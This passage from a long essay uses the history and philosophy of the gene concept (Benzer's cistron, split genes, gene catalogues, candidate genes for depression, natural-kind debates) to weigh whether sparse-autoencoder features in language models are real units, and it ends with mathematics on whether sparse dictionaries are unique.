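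1. Choose two mutants, neither of which can grow in strain K alone.
2. Infect strain K with both at once, so that each bacterium contains both kinds of viral DNA.
3. See whether the viruses multiply. If they do, each has supplied what the other lacked, so the mutations have damaged different functions. If they do not, both mutants lack the same function.
4. As a control, put both mutations in a single virus and infect the bacteria with that virus and a normal one. The normal virus can supply everything, so growth should follow. If it does not, one of the mutations may be interfering with growth, and the failure in step 3 would not show that the two mutants lack the same function.

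In the control, the two mutations are on the same piece of DNA, an arrangement called *cis*, while in the main test they are on different pieces, an arrangement called *trans*. Benzer combined the two words to name the unit of function the *cistron*. The test can define a unit only if its results are consistent. If mutant 1 fails to complement mutant 2, and mutant 2 fails to complement mutant 3, then 1 should also fail to complement 3. Benzer's mutants fell into two groups, which he called A and B, except for some that had lost large pieces of DNA.

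Benzer used a separate test for recombination. He infected strain B, in which all the mutants could grow, with two mutants at once, and then transferred their offspring to strain K. Only a virus whose DNA had recombined to carry neither mutation could grow there. Such viruses appeared even when both mutations belonged to the same cistron, so crossing over could occur within a unit of function. Benzer mapped hundreds of mutable sites within the two cistrons, and these also lay in a line.

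He concluded that geneticists needed three words instead of one, and proposed "muton" for the unit of mutation, "recon" for the unit of recombination and "cistron" for the unit of function. Biologists now know that mutation and recombination can both occur at the level of a single base pair, the smallest step in the DNA sequence, whereas a cistron is usually hundreds or thousands of base pairs long. The picture of the gene as an indivisible bead was wrong, but the linear order of genes and the idea of a unit of function survived. Of the new words, only "cistron" gained much use, and most biologists went on saying "gene".

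### From one enzyme to split genes

The complementation test can show that two mutations damage the same function, but not what that function is. George Beadle and Edward Tatum had given an answer in the 1940s. They worked with a bread mould that normally makes most of the nutrients it needs, and looked for mutants that could grow only when given a particular nutrient. Suppose the mould converts substance P into Q and Q into R, with a different enzyme for each step. A mutant that grows on R but not on Q must lack the second enzyme. Results like this supported the hypothesis that each gene is responsible for one enzyme.

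The hypothesis was corrected to one gene, one protein chain, because some genes produce proteins that are not enzymes and some proteins consist of several different chains. By 1967, researchers had worked out the code by which each group of three DNA bases specifies a link in a protein chain. For a short time the different ideas of the gene seemed to fit together. A gene was a stretch of DNA with a definite place on a map, it specified one chain, and damage to it showed up in a complementation test.

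In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod showed that bacteria switch on the genes for digesting milk sugar only when the sugar is present. Without it, a protein binds to a nearby stretch of DNA, called the operator, and blocks the genes. A mutation in the operator can change what the bacterium does, much as a mutation in a gene can, but the operator does not code for a protein. Whether it is part of the gene depends on whether we define a gene by its effect on a trait or by the amino acid chain it specifies.

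In the late 1970s, researchers found that the DNA that codes for a protein could be interrupted. In viruses that infect animal cells, the RNA that carried the instructions for a protein matched several separate pieces of DNA. The cell copies the whole region into RNA, cuts out some parts and joins the rest, a process called *splicing*. Most human genes turned out to work this way. Walter Gilbert named the discarded parts *introns* and the retained parts *exons*, and proposed replacing the cistron with a larger unit, the whole region that the cell copies.

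Cells can also join the exons of one gene in different ways. If a cell can include or skip each of three exons independently, one gene could produce eight different messages. In stranger cases, cells join pieces of RNA copied from different chromosomes or change individual letters of the RNA after copying it. Biologists had to abandon the idea that a gene is one unbroken stretch of DNA with one product.

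Alternative splicing can even prevent the complementation test from picking out a single unit. Suppose an organism needs two proteins from the same gene. Both proteins use exon 2, but only the first uses exon 1 and only the second uses exon 3. A mutant with damage in exon 1 still makes the second protein, and a mutant with damage in exon 3 still makes the first, so together they make both proteins. But neither can make up for damage in exon 2, which removes both proteins. By the test, the mutations in exons 1 and 2 belong to the same unit, as do those in exons 2 and 3, but those in exons 1 and 3 do not. The mutations therefore can't be divided consistently into cistrons, although the test still gives correct information about which products an organism lacks.

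### ENCODE and the 2007 definition

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the whole sequence of human DNA and find all its genes. Its successor, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), started in 2003 to find every functional part of the genome, including those that do not code for proteins. Its researchers found that cells copy most of the genome into RNA. The copied regions often overlap, some products come from widely separated pieces of DNA, and the sequences that control a gene can be scattered far away from it. Biologists had known of examples of all this before but had regarded them as exceptions, until ENCODE's results made them look typical.

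In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed a definition to fit these results. They defined a gene as the union of the DNA sequences that encode a coherent set of final products, either proteins or functional RNA molecules, which may overlap. Suppose a cell copies a region with four coding pieces, A, B, C and D, into one RNA and uses it to make three proteins, one from A and B, one from B and C, and one from D alone. The first two proteins share B, so A, B and C together form one gene. D is a separate gene, even though it was copied into the same RNA. Introns and control sequences are not part of either gene.

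This definition no longer requires a gene to be continuous or to have only one product. It still ties a gene to a function, so biologists have to decide which products are functional, which has proved difficult. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium assigned a biochemical function to about 80 percent of the genome, and critics objected that a cell may copy a stretch of DNA without anything depending on the copy.

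### Current gene catalogues

Biologists still have not finished listing the human genes. *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2023) describes how estimates of the number of protein-coding genes fell from 50,000–100,000 in the 1980s to 30,000–40,000 in 2001, when the first drafts of the genome appeared, and then to just under 20,000. Part of the fall came from better evidence about which sequences produce proteins.

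The most recent comparison, *The state of the human coding gene catalogues* (Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress, 2025), combined the three main catalogues and found 21,871 genes that at least one of them listed as coding for a protein. All three listed 19,268 of these genes as coding, but they disagreed about the other 2,603, or almost one in eight.

Some of these disagreements are about how to count. The largest group is 669 *readthrough* genes, where the cell keeps copying past the end of one gene into the next. Another 429 entries are fragments that immune cells assemble into antibodies and similar proteins. One catalogue does not list these fragments as ordinary coding genes. Curators could settle both cases by adopting a common rule. Without these two groups, about 1,500 disputed genes remain, a third fewer than in a comparable analysis in 2018. Many of these disputes are about facts,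 such as whether a sequence is a working gene or a *pseudogene*, a defective copy of one.

Maquedano and colleagues think as many as 3,000 of the listed genes may not code for proteins. Their methods have some support. In 2014, members of the same group flagged 2,001 doubtful genes in one catalogue, using warning signs such as the lack of similar genes in other species. The catalogue's curators later withdrew or reclassified 908 of them. But genes are harder to remove from a catalogue than to add, because nobody can prove that a sequence never produces a protein, and scientists get more credit for finding genes than for removing them.

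Researchers agree much less about genes whose final product is RNA. Several groups keep lists of these genes, and Amaral and colleagues report that the lists overlap relatively little. Many of the RNA molecules are rare and have no known function, so they could come from undiscovered genes or be noise. Total gene counts therefore depend heavily on what researchers include. *CHESS 3*, a paper presenting another catalogue, cites a count of 63,494 genes for the first complete human genome, of which only 19,969 code for proteins.

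The rule for drawing boundaries between genes also has a problem. Catalogues usually treat all overlapping RNA copies from one place as a single gene, and put a boundary where there is a gap. As methods for reading long RNA molecules improve, researchers find more copies that run from one gene into the next. Amaral and colleagues warn that under the present rule almost all neighbouring genes could eventually merge, leaving one "super gene" on each chromosome, and they take this as a reason to change the rule. It would be strange to conclude that humans have only a couple of dozen genes, since the shorter units would still have their own products and cause their own diseases when damaged.

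These choices affect medical diagnosis. Doctors looking for the cause of a genetic disease do not normally consider exons missing from the catalogue. Amaral and colleagues describe a patient with seizures whose test came back negative because the catalogue lacked some exons of the gene *CDKL5*. Researchers found the cause only after updating the gene's entry.

### What the gene can show about features

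Geneticists could correctly predict the results of crosses with maps whose "beads" turned out to be divisible. A unit can therefore be useful even if better methods keep changing its boundaries. The gene's history also makes it hard to claim, without further argument, that such a unit was never real, although philosophers disagree about how much of the early gene survived. So when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several, this alone does not show that the original latent corresponded to nothing.

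But the gene's success does not show that features will be equally successful. We know the gene's history so well because it succeeded. Charles Darwin proposed that all parts of the body send particles called gemmules to the reproductive organs, and he could also explain many facts about heredity with them. Biologists looking back today might have picked gemmules as the precedent for features and drawn the opposite lesson. Biologists have kept the word "gene" for more than a century, but partly because it was convenient and partly because they were willing to change its meaning. Interpretability researchers could keep the word "feature" in the same way, whether or not networks contain such units.

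The history of the gene is more useful as a source of tests. Interpretability researchers can look for predictions about features that are as easy to refute as the predictions that map distances would add up and that Bridges's exceptional females would carry an extra chromosome. Only experiments on networks will show whether the predictions about features hold.

The comparison is weakest on resolution. Benzer saw finer detail than Sturtevant because he could count many more offspring, and the refinement ended at the single base pair, the smallest unit that can recombine. Training a larger dictionary on the same activations fits a new set of directions rather than just showing the old latents in more detail, and the result depends on the dictionary's size and the penalty on activity as well as on the network. There is no known equivalent of the base pair at which the splitting must stop. Flies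 of one species also inherit their chromosomes from common ancestors, so a map made with one stock usually works for another. Two networks trained separately from random starting values have no common ancestor, so any agreement between their features would need a different explanation, such as similar training data or a similar task.

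## Philosophers and biologists on whether genes are natural kinds

By the early 2000s, a biologist could use "gene" to mean a factor that tracks a trait in breeding experiments, a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, or a scattered set of sequences that a cell uses together. Philosophers disagree about whether these are the same thing described differently, and whether any of them is a natural kind. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem with the word "feature".

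### Are Mendel's genes pieces of DNA?

In the late 1960s, the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner argued that molecular genetics was *reducing* classical genetics. He meant that scientists could derive a slightly corrected version of classical genetics from molecular genetics by adding definitions that translated the classical terms. The most important definitions identified each classical gene with a particular DNA sequence, so if Schaffner was right, classical genes are as real as DNA.

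David Hull objected in the 1970s that classical and molecular terms do not match in either direction. One version of a gene, or *allele*, is dominant over another if a single copy is enough to produce its trait. This can happen for many molecular reasons. A normal allele may be dominant because one copy makes enough of an enzyme. A faulty allele may be dominant because its protein spoils a structure that it builds together with normal proteins. Conversely, one molecular difference can fit several classical descriptions. The change in DNA that causes sickle-cell disease is recessive for severe anaemia, which takes two copies, but dominant for resistance to malaria, which needs only one.

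Alexander Rosenberg replied that classical genes could still be nothing more than molecules. Two organisms cannot differ in their classical genetic properties unless they also differ in their molecules, a relation that philosophers call *supervenience*. Each case of dominance is then a molecular process, even if the cases share no molecular description. This seems right, but it does little to show that the classical categories are good. Having an odd number of adenine bases also supervenes on a genome's molecules, but nobody would call the genomes with that property a natural kind. Similarly, every latent that a sparse autoencoder computes from a network's activations depends entirely on those activations, whether or not it corresponds to a unit the network uses.

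Philip Kitcher went further than Hull, arguing in 1984 that classical genetics had no real laws to derive and that molecular detail would not improve its best explanations. For instance, genes on different chromosomes sort independently because pairs of chromosomes line up and separate independently when eggs and sperm form. Anyone who understands this gains little by learning the chemistry of DNA. Michael Ruse thought that molecular genetics had replaced the older theory, because the classical gene was supposed to be a single unit of function, mutation and recombination, and the molecular gene is not. But geneticists still use classical crosses to find genes to study chemically, which would be odd if the newer theory had made the older one obsolete.

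### Genes as difference makers

C. Kenneth Waters argued in the 1990s that philosophers in this debate had misdescribed what classical genes explain. In his view, a classical gene explained why some flies in a population have red eyes and others do not, rather than why any one fly has red eyes. Molecular genetics can explain the same thing by finding the difference in DNA that is responsible in each case, even though the molecular details may vary from case to case, as Hull said.

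On this account, which gene counts as the gene for a trait depends on the population. Suppose flies need two enzymes, A and B, to make a brown eye pigment. In a stock where every fly has B but some lack A, a geneticist will correctly trace the difference in eye colour to the gene that encodes A. In a stock where every fly has A but some lack B, the geneticist will correctly trace it to the gene that encodes B. If every fly in a stock has both enzymes, there is no difference to trace, so no gene is "for" eye colour in this sense, even though every fly still needs both enzymes to make the pigment.

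Inferring what a gene normally does from the difference it makes is also risky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deleting a gene often does not affect development as expected, because its product is part of a large network in which other molecules can take over. Waters's account can accommodate this, since a deletion that changes nothing is not a difference maker for that trait in that organism, but we still could not tell from the deletion whether the gene was involved.

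Waters gave a separate account of the molecular gene. DNA, RNA and protein chains are all sequences, and their parts correspond in order. On his account, a gene is the set of DNA bases that corresponds to the RNA or protein a researcher is studying. The gene for the first RNA copy includes the introns that the cell later cuts out, but the gene for the finished protein does not. Two researchers studying different stages could therefore draw different boundaries without either being wrong.

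The philosophers Griffiths and Stotz, in *Genes in the Postgenomic Era*, found some support for Waters's account in how biologists use the word "exon". It once meant a segment that the cell translates into protein, but many biologists now include any segment that survives splicing. In a 2005 web search, they found 26 definitions, of which 16 covered only coding sequences, 5 allowed untranslated segments and 5 were unclear. They think the meaning shifted as more biologists became interested in RNA itself, which is what Waters's account would lead us to expect. They also noticed that when overlapping stretches of DNA give rise to two very different products, biologists usually count two genes, but when the products are similar, they count one gene with alternative products. This complicates the account, because biologists can't determine from the correspondence between DNA and product alone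 how similar the products must be to count as products of one gene.

### Did geneticists keep talking about the same thing?

Kripke and Putnam, whose work inspired the view that kinds have hidden essences, also offered a theory of how words for kinds get their meaning. On a simple version, people point to some samples and name them, and the word then refers to whatever kind the samples belong to. Early speakers could therefore talk about water while having false beliefs about what it was, and chemists could later discover that it was H₂O. The theory suggests a neat history of the gene, in which early geneticists named a kind by its effects and molecular biologists discovered its essence.

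Pointing at an inherited difference between pea plants does not single out one kind of thing inside them. Kitcher argued in 1982 that biologists had always fixed the reference of "gene" in more than one way. A biologist might give an explicit definition, defer to how experts use the word, or refer directly to something in an experiment. Kitcher called the set of these ways the word's *reference potential*. On his account, classical geneticists could have been referring to any piece of a chromosome that could make a heritable difference, and molecular biologists to templates for useful molecules. Both groups could be natural kinds, even though a stretch of DNA that only switches other genes on and off belongs to the first but not the second.

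Kitcher still saw progress in this history, because biologists dropped definitions that matched nothing and stopped relying on uses of the word "gene" that did not pick out a significant kind. But they can judge which uses failed only by the biology of their time, and biologists learned much of what they now know about how cells use DNA after his proposal.

Richard Burian wanted to explain how people with incompatible theories could disagree about genes. William Bateson, who named the field of genetics, believed that a recessive trait appears when a factor is missing, and he rejected the theory that chromosomes carry genes. He and Morgan's group could still argue about that theory, so they must have been talking about the same thing. Burian answered that they shared a loose description of what genes do, which left open what genes are made of, and that each research group added its own more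 exact criteria. The drawback is that a description can be so loose that no discovery could refute it. If "gene" meant only "whatever in the egg or sperm affects inheritance", it would have been almost impossible for genes not to exist.

Marcel Weber used the term "floating reference" to describe how the word "gene" changed what it referred to. In his account, it first covered anything that behaved like a unit in Mendel's crosses. It became narrower when geneticists required a gene to have a place on a chromosome, widened again to include the genes of bacteria and viruses, and then narrowed to DNA sequences that determine the sequence of a protein. He attributes these changes to the variation that evolution produces, not to careless language. No two genes are exactly alike, so there are several good ways to group them, as with species.

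Weber's account needs some limit on how far the reference of "gene" can float, or else we could never say that geneticists had changed the subject. He found one in laboratory practice. Researchers who study how fly embryos develop have often located a gene by classical methods and then used that result to isolate and sequence the DNA. The classical and molecular categories do not have exactly the same members, but they overlap enough that researchers can use one to search for the other. Ingo Brigandt adds that a change of meaning can be rational if it serves the aims for which scientists use the word, and that these aims gradually shifted from predicting inheritance to explaining how cells make molecules.

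### Gene-P and gene-D

Lenny Moss's distinction between two gene concepts is probably the most useful one for thinking about features. A *gene-P* is identified by the trait it predicts ("P" can stand for "phenotype" or "prediction"). A *gene-D* is identified as a resource for development, a particular piece of DNA from which cells make particular molecules.

If we know only that someone has a gene-P for blue eyes, we don't know their DNA sequence, because blue eyes result from a shortage of brown pigment in the iris and many different changes to DNA could cause that shortage. With a gene-D, we know the sequence but not the trait, because cells in many tissues may use the gene's protein for different purposes. For example, losing the protein might affect eyesight even if the gene is no more important to the eye than hundreds of others.

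Moss thinks much loose talk of a "gene for" a trait comes from confusing gene-P with gene-D. A gene-P carries information in the sense that we can use it to predict a trait, while a gene-D does so in the sense that its sequence is a template for a molecule. If we forget the difference, we may conclude that a piece of DNA contains instructions for a trait such as blue eyes, which neither concept supports.

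Jonathan Kaplan and Massimo Pigliucci have defended "gene for" talk in evolutionary biology. Natural selection acts on differences between organisms, so it may be enough there to say which genetic difference goes with which difference in a trait. The same DNA can also fit both of Moss's concepts. Weber notes that biologists often first notice a gene as a gene-P and discover its many other roles only after isolating it. Moss's distinction is therefore between two ways of picking out genes, and it is a mistake to treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for the other.

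### The genes "for" depression

Research on depression shows how serious this mistake can be. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37 percent of the variation in people's susceptibility. From the early 1990s, researchers tried to find the genes responsible by choosing candidates whose products seemed relevant. The favourite was *SLC6A4*, which encodes a protein that returns the chemical messenger serotonin to nerve cells. Many antidepressants act on this protein. The DNA that controls the gene comes in a long and a short version.

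Early studies reported that such variants were associated with depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. One influential explanation was that the short version raised the risk mainly in people who had been through stressful events. Many researchers then looked for similar interactions between genes and experiences. The median sample in 103 such studies published between 2000 and 2009 was 345 people. New findings were statistically significant 96 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for attempted replications.

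In 2019, Richard Border and his colleagues tested these ideas on far more people. They identified 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of the genes, most studies had focused on one variant. The team registered its analyses in advance, then compared these variants with eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis and current severity, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It also tested whether the variants mattered more for people who had experienced trauma or poverty, and whether other common variants in the same genes had any effect.

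Only one of the 16 variants passed the team's threshold for an effect on its own, and on only one of the eight measures. Each copy of one of that variant's alleles was associated with a severity score about 1.7 percent lower. The threshold was lenient enough that we would expect about 0.4 false positives over roughly 120 such tests even if no variant had an effect. None of the 512 tests for interactions with trauma or poverty passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One gene, *DRD2*, was clearly associated with diagnosis in one of the two main datasets but not the other, and the reason is still unclear.

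Bad data probably don't explain this null result, because the same data showed a known risk. People who reported abuse in childhood had about 1.66 times the odds of a depression diagnosis. The team also simulated much worse measurement. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been assigned by coin toss, a sample this large would almost certainly have revealed effects big enough for small studies to detect.

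University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) reports the team's conclusion that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants, each with a tiny effect. The strongest single variant known at the time multiplied the odds of depression by only 1.044. A study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, roughly a hundred times the median sample in the earlier work on interactions. A later systematic review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, also reports very small effects at each of the dozens to hundreds of places in the genome now associated with depression. It considers a large, reproducible interaction between one common variant and something like exercise unlikely, but does not rule it out.

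Researchers were right that the genes existed. *SLC6A4* has a known sequence and a known product, so it is a gene-D. Their mistake was to claim that its common variants were useful genes-P for depression. They had chosen candidate genes for what their products do, expecting this to show which differences would predict illness. But a gene can be essential to a process even if its common variants differ too little to matter. So *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, a candidate-gene study that mostly supports the team's conclusions, cautions that the lack of an association does not rule out a role for a gene.

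The same thing could happen with a latent labelled "deception". The direction might be a real part of the computation, with reproducible effects on later layers, and the claim that it is "for" deception might still be false. A few dozen examples that fit the label would be weak evidence, as the small studies of depression were. A better test, modelled on the comparison of the 18 candidate genes with other genes, would be whether the labelled latent predicts deceptive answers better than latents that nobody chose for the purpose.

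### One gene concept or several?

Griffiths and Stotz think biologists need at least three concepts of the gene. The table sets them beside Moss's gene-D.

| Concept | How biologists pick one out | What they use it for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental gene (similar to gene-P) | By a difference in a trait that follows Mendel's rules | Predicting inheritance and modelling evolution | The DNA sequence |
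| Nominal gene | By a sequence that resembles the standard examples from early molecular biology | Naming and counting genes in databases | Whether it matches the genes that other biologists have in mind |
| Postgenomic gene | By the product, however the cell assembles it from DNA | Studying how cells use the genome | How many genes a region contains |
| Gene-D | By its molecular sequence and products | Studying its roles in development | Which trait, if any, it predicts |

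The instrumental gene has been compared to a centre of mass, which physicists use to calculate how forces will move an object. Geneticists use genes in this way when they study traits such as height. In 1918, the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that the resemblance between relatives could be explained by a large number of genes, each making a small, equal contribution to the trait. Geneticists could use this model without believing that anyone would ever find those particular genes.

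Biologists still need the instrumental gene alongside the newer concepts. Some stretches of DNA only separate a gene from the sequences that control its neighbours. They have no product, so they are not molecular genes. But a change in one of them can alter a trait, pass to offspring and spread by natural selection, and a theory of evolution that ignored it would give wrong predictions. Griffiths and Stotz describe postgenomic genes as "things you can do with your genome". The same DNA can be part of different genes in different cells, depending on what the cells make from it.

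Classical geneticists could not test the gene concept by crossing alone, because they assumed that genes existed and then worked out which genes would account for their results. When a trait appeared in fewer offspring than expected, they could say that the gene had low "penetrance", meaning that it does not always show its effect. This approach was productive, but Morgan had warned that it could let geneticists explain almost any result, and that danger remained until chromosomes and later DNA gave them independent checks. A sparse autoencoder is likewise built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, so evidence against that assumption is likely to come from elsewhere.

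Some philosophers think this pluralism gives up too much. Tudor Baetu argues that biologists who annotate genomes still identify genes by sequence, and have handled splicing by describing the sequence more fully. The signals that mark where a cell cuts RNA are sequences too, so a gene can be a set of instructions with several possible outcomes. The usual objection is that the outcome also depends on the state of the cell. Baetu can accept this, because he claims only that the sequence determines which outcomes are possible. A more serious problem is that biologists often infer similar functions from similar sequences, and Monika Piotrowska has argued that this inference is often unjustified because cells use genes in such complex ways.

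Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille see an advantage in the lack of a fixed definition, because a vague word can be adapted to the needs of a new field while still connecting it to older ones. Evelyn Fox Keller and David Harel, among others, have instead proposed new terms to replace or supplement "gene". Eva Neumann-Held suggested keeping the word but applying it to the whole process that yields a product, though it is hard to say where such a process begins and ends. Defenders of the ordinary word point out that DNA is often the easiest part of a cell to alter deliberately, so biologists need some way to talk about its parts. Vagueness does most harm when a claim moves between fields. For example, a patient can mistake a statistical association for a biological mechanism, because the word "gene" doesn't distinguish the two.

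### A survey of biologists

If there are several gene concepts, we would expect biologists in different fields to think about genes differently. Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), in *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, tested this with a questionnaire for biological scientists at the University of Sydney. They turned philosophers' proposals into questions that members of different fields were expected to answer differently. The results tentatively supported some of the predicted differences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the survey as evidence that biologists who identify with different subfields prefer different concepts.

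This evidence is modest because it comes from one university, and two of the three researchers defended the view that there are several gene concepts. Like the survey of neuroscientists, it can show only how people use a word. In *Genes*, Stotz and Griffiths describe their aim as mapping the variation in the concept and exploring its causes and effects, rather than finding a correct definition.

### The case for a natural kind

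In *The Gene as a Natural Kind*, Bellazzi (2023) defends the more ambitious view that the gene is a natural kind. She considers only the molecular gene, not the gene of classical genetics. She takes this to be a set of nucleic acid sequences, not necessarily adjacent, that a cell can transcribe to make a particular product. Its two core properties are that it consists of nucleic acid and that it has the function of encoding something. Her opponents think genes are just whichever stretches of DNA biologists find it useful to label.

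Bellazzi relies on Khalidi's account of kinds. The category must appear in established science, though that is not enough by itself, since "hysteria" once did too. It must also be projectible, so that what we learn from some members holds for others, and its members must be nodes in a causal network. Her example is *DCS2*, a gene in baker's yeast that encodes a protein that helps the cell respond to heat. Because different yeast cells carry the same gene and make the same protein from it, biologists can apply what they learn from one cell to others, and to some extent to the related genes in humans and mice. The gene is also a node in a causal network, since its sequence helps cause the cell to make the protein, and the protein affects how the cell deals with heat.

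Most of what biologists can project in this example, though, is about *DCS2* rather than genes in general. Learning that *DCS2* helps yeast respond to heat gives us no reason to expect the same of another gene. Bellazzi replies that her argument depends only on the two core properties, which all genes share. These properties do support some general expectations. If a biologist learns that an unfamiliar stretch of DNA is a gene, she can expect enzymes to copy it into RNA and some changes to its sequence to change the product. The category "gene" therefore seems projectible, but much less informative than the category "*DCS2*".

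There could be a similar gap for features. Curve detectors in image networks might form a good kind, with members that resemble one another in many ways, even if "feature" in general supports few predictions. In that case, the success of the best-studied features would not show that every latent in a dictionary is real.

Bellazzi acknowledges that her conclusion depends on accepting Khalidi's account. Someone who thinks that every kind has a hidden essence would probably reject the conclusion, since no particular sequence is common to all genes. She also suggests that realism helped research, because Hermann Muller's belief that genes were material units encouraged biologists to look for them. However, Morgan's group did very well without settling whether genes were real. Muller's influence is a reason to investigate whether a unit is real, but it is not evidence that the unit is real.

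### Positions that could apply to features

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that cells use particular stretches of DNA as templates and that genes and traits do not match one to one. Most also agree that no single definition of the gene suits every field. They disagree mainly about whether the molecular gene is one natural kind, several overlapping kinds or a convenient label, and about how much of the classical concept of the gene it retains.

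Some of these positions depend on genes being made of distinct material. Baetu's argument and the nominal gene both rely on a sequence that researchers can look up, and Bellazzi's definition requires nucleic acid. A piece of DNA remains in the cell when nothing is using it, and a biologist can cut it out, copy it and put it into another organism. In a network's activations, the same list of numbers carries every active direction at once. The closest equivalent to DNA would be the weights that write a direction and the weights that read it, since these persist from one input to the next. But the same weights usually serve many directions, so an engineer cannot remove one feature's weights as cleanly as a biologist can remove a gene. Bellazzi's argument could still apply to features if we dropped its requirement about material and kept those about function and causes, as Khalidi's account allows.

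Waters's account doesn't require a unit to be a separate piece of material, so a feature could be whatever makes the difference between a network's answers on some inputs and its answers on others. The result would depend on the inputs, just as the gene for eye colour depended on the stock of flies. If none of an auditor's test cases elicited deception, there would be no difference to trace, so this kind of search would find no feature for deception even in a model capable of it.

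Moss's distinction also applies to latents, although it is harder to apply there. Biologists can establish what a gene-D is without mentioning any trait, by reading its sequence and finding its product. A latent's label usually comes from the inputs that activate it. To draw Moss's distinction for latents, researchers would need to identify a latent's part in the computation without relying on its label.

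Kitcher's and Burian's accounts of reference have a problem when the word has to apply to more than one network. Unlike flies, separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so it is not obvious what would make a feature in one the same as a feature in another. A loose description such as "whatever detects Arabic text" could apply to both networks, but the mechanisms it refers to might be quite different.

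The instrumental gene may be the best model for a unit with no material of its own. A ring's centre of mass lies in the empty space at its middle, yet physicists can use it to predict how the ring will move. A feature could likewise be legitimate if it supported accurate predictions, even if no separate part of the network corresponded to it. But the masses and positions of a ring's parts determine its centre of mass exactly, so everyone who calculates it correctly gets the same answer. The analogy would hold only if a network's activations determined its features in a similar way.

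## Mathematical results on whether a set of features is unique

The analogy with a centre of mass requires that a network's activations allow only one set of features. Whether they do is partly a mathematical question. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data determine it up to trivial changes, such as listing the same directions in a different order. Engineers use sparse descriptions to compress images and remove noise from recordings, so mathematicians were studying when such descriptions are identifiable long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model.

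### What a proof of uniqueness would establish

Accurate reconstruction alone cannot determine a unique set of features. As with the axes of the residual stream, we can rotate an autoencoder's coordinates and undo the rotation in the decoder without changing the reconstruction. Choosing one set over the others requires another criterion, which in an SAE is sparsity.

A proof that only one sparse dictionary fits a network's activations would not show that the network computes with the directions in that dictionary. It would only answer the objection that researchers might have found a completely different dictionary that fits equally well. Every whole number can be written in exactly one way in decimal and exactly one way in binary, but this does not make the digits parts of the number. Similarly, the directions along which activations vary most are normally unique, which is no reason to think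 that the network uses them as units. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accordingly treat identifiability as a claim about what researchers can reliably recover, "not about what entities exist".

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same active latents. Researchers can check whether runs agree without knowing the true features. Disagreement would be more informative than agreement, because runs that disagree cannot all have found the one true set, while runs that agree may all have made the same mistake.

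### When a dictionary allows only one sparse code

Even if we know the dictionary, an activation may not determine which latents are active. For example, suppose the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1, 2) is exactly A at strength 1 plus B at strength 2, but it is also exactly B at strength 2/3 plus C at strength 5/3. Both codes have two active latents.

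*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews conditions that rule out such ties. If two codes produce the same activation, subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of directions that adds up to zero. The dictionary's *spark* is the smallest number of directions that can cancel out in this way. Two codes with *k* active entries each involve at most 2*k* directions between them, so they cannot tie if 2*k* is less than the spark. In the example, the spark is 3 because 0.6A + 0.8B − C = 0, so only codes with a single active entry are guaranteed to be unique.

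Finding the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it could mean searching through a vast number of combinations. It is much easier to calculate the *coherence*, μ, which is the largest overlap between any two directions. The overlap is how far one direction of length one extends along the other, ignoring the sign. A code with *k* active entries is the sparsest one possible if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

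To see why, suppose that *p* directions of length one cancel out, and consider the one with the greatest strength. The other *p* − 1 must cancel it, but each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So (*p* − 1)μ must be at least 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Under the same condition, an L1 penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active entries, also selects the sparsest code if the reconstruction is exact.

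We can apply this to one of the dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from the company OpenAI. It has 49,152 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. With so many directions in so few dimensions, some must overlap. A result known as the Welch bound gives the smallest possible coherence for *m* directions in *n* dimensions:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{49{,}152-768}{768 \times 49{,}151}} \approx 0.036$$

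Even with the best possible arrangement of directions, *k* must be less than about 14.5, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active entries. The dictionary has about 42 active latents per token. A guarantee for 42 would need a coherence below about 0.012, and this many directions can have a coherence that low only in at least about 6,000 dimensions. A learned dictionary is also unlikely to have the best possible arrangement. If just one pair of its directions had an overlap of 0.5, the guarantee would cover only one active entry.

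This does not prove that rival codes exist, because the guarantee is for the worst case, in which every direction overlaps with the others as much as the worst pair does. If someone chose the 49,152 directions at random, almost certainly no set of 768 or fewer would cancel out, and any code with up to 384 active entries would be the sparsest. 42 is well below that limit. But training does not choose directions at random, so we cannot assume that this higher limit applies.

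Both limits also assume exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve, so two codes can fit almost equally well even when the mathematics rules out an exact tie. If two directions have an overlap of 0.99, replacing one with the other at the best strength gives an error of only about 2 percent of the squared length of the replaced direction's contribution. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to about a third of the variance in the activations unexplained, so such a substitution could easily go unnoticed.

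### Recovering the dictionary

Researchers do not know the dictionary in advance and have to learn it from the same activations. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that they can recover it under these conditions:

1. Each activation really is a sum of at most *k* directions from a fixed dictionary of *m* directions.
2. Two different codes with at most *k* active entries never produce the same activation.
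3. The data contain enough examples of every possible set of *k* active directions. If the strengths are random, *k* + 1 examples of each set are enough.
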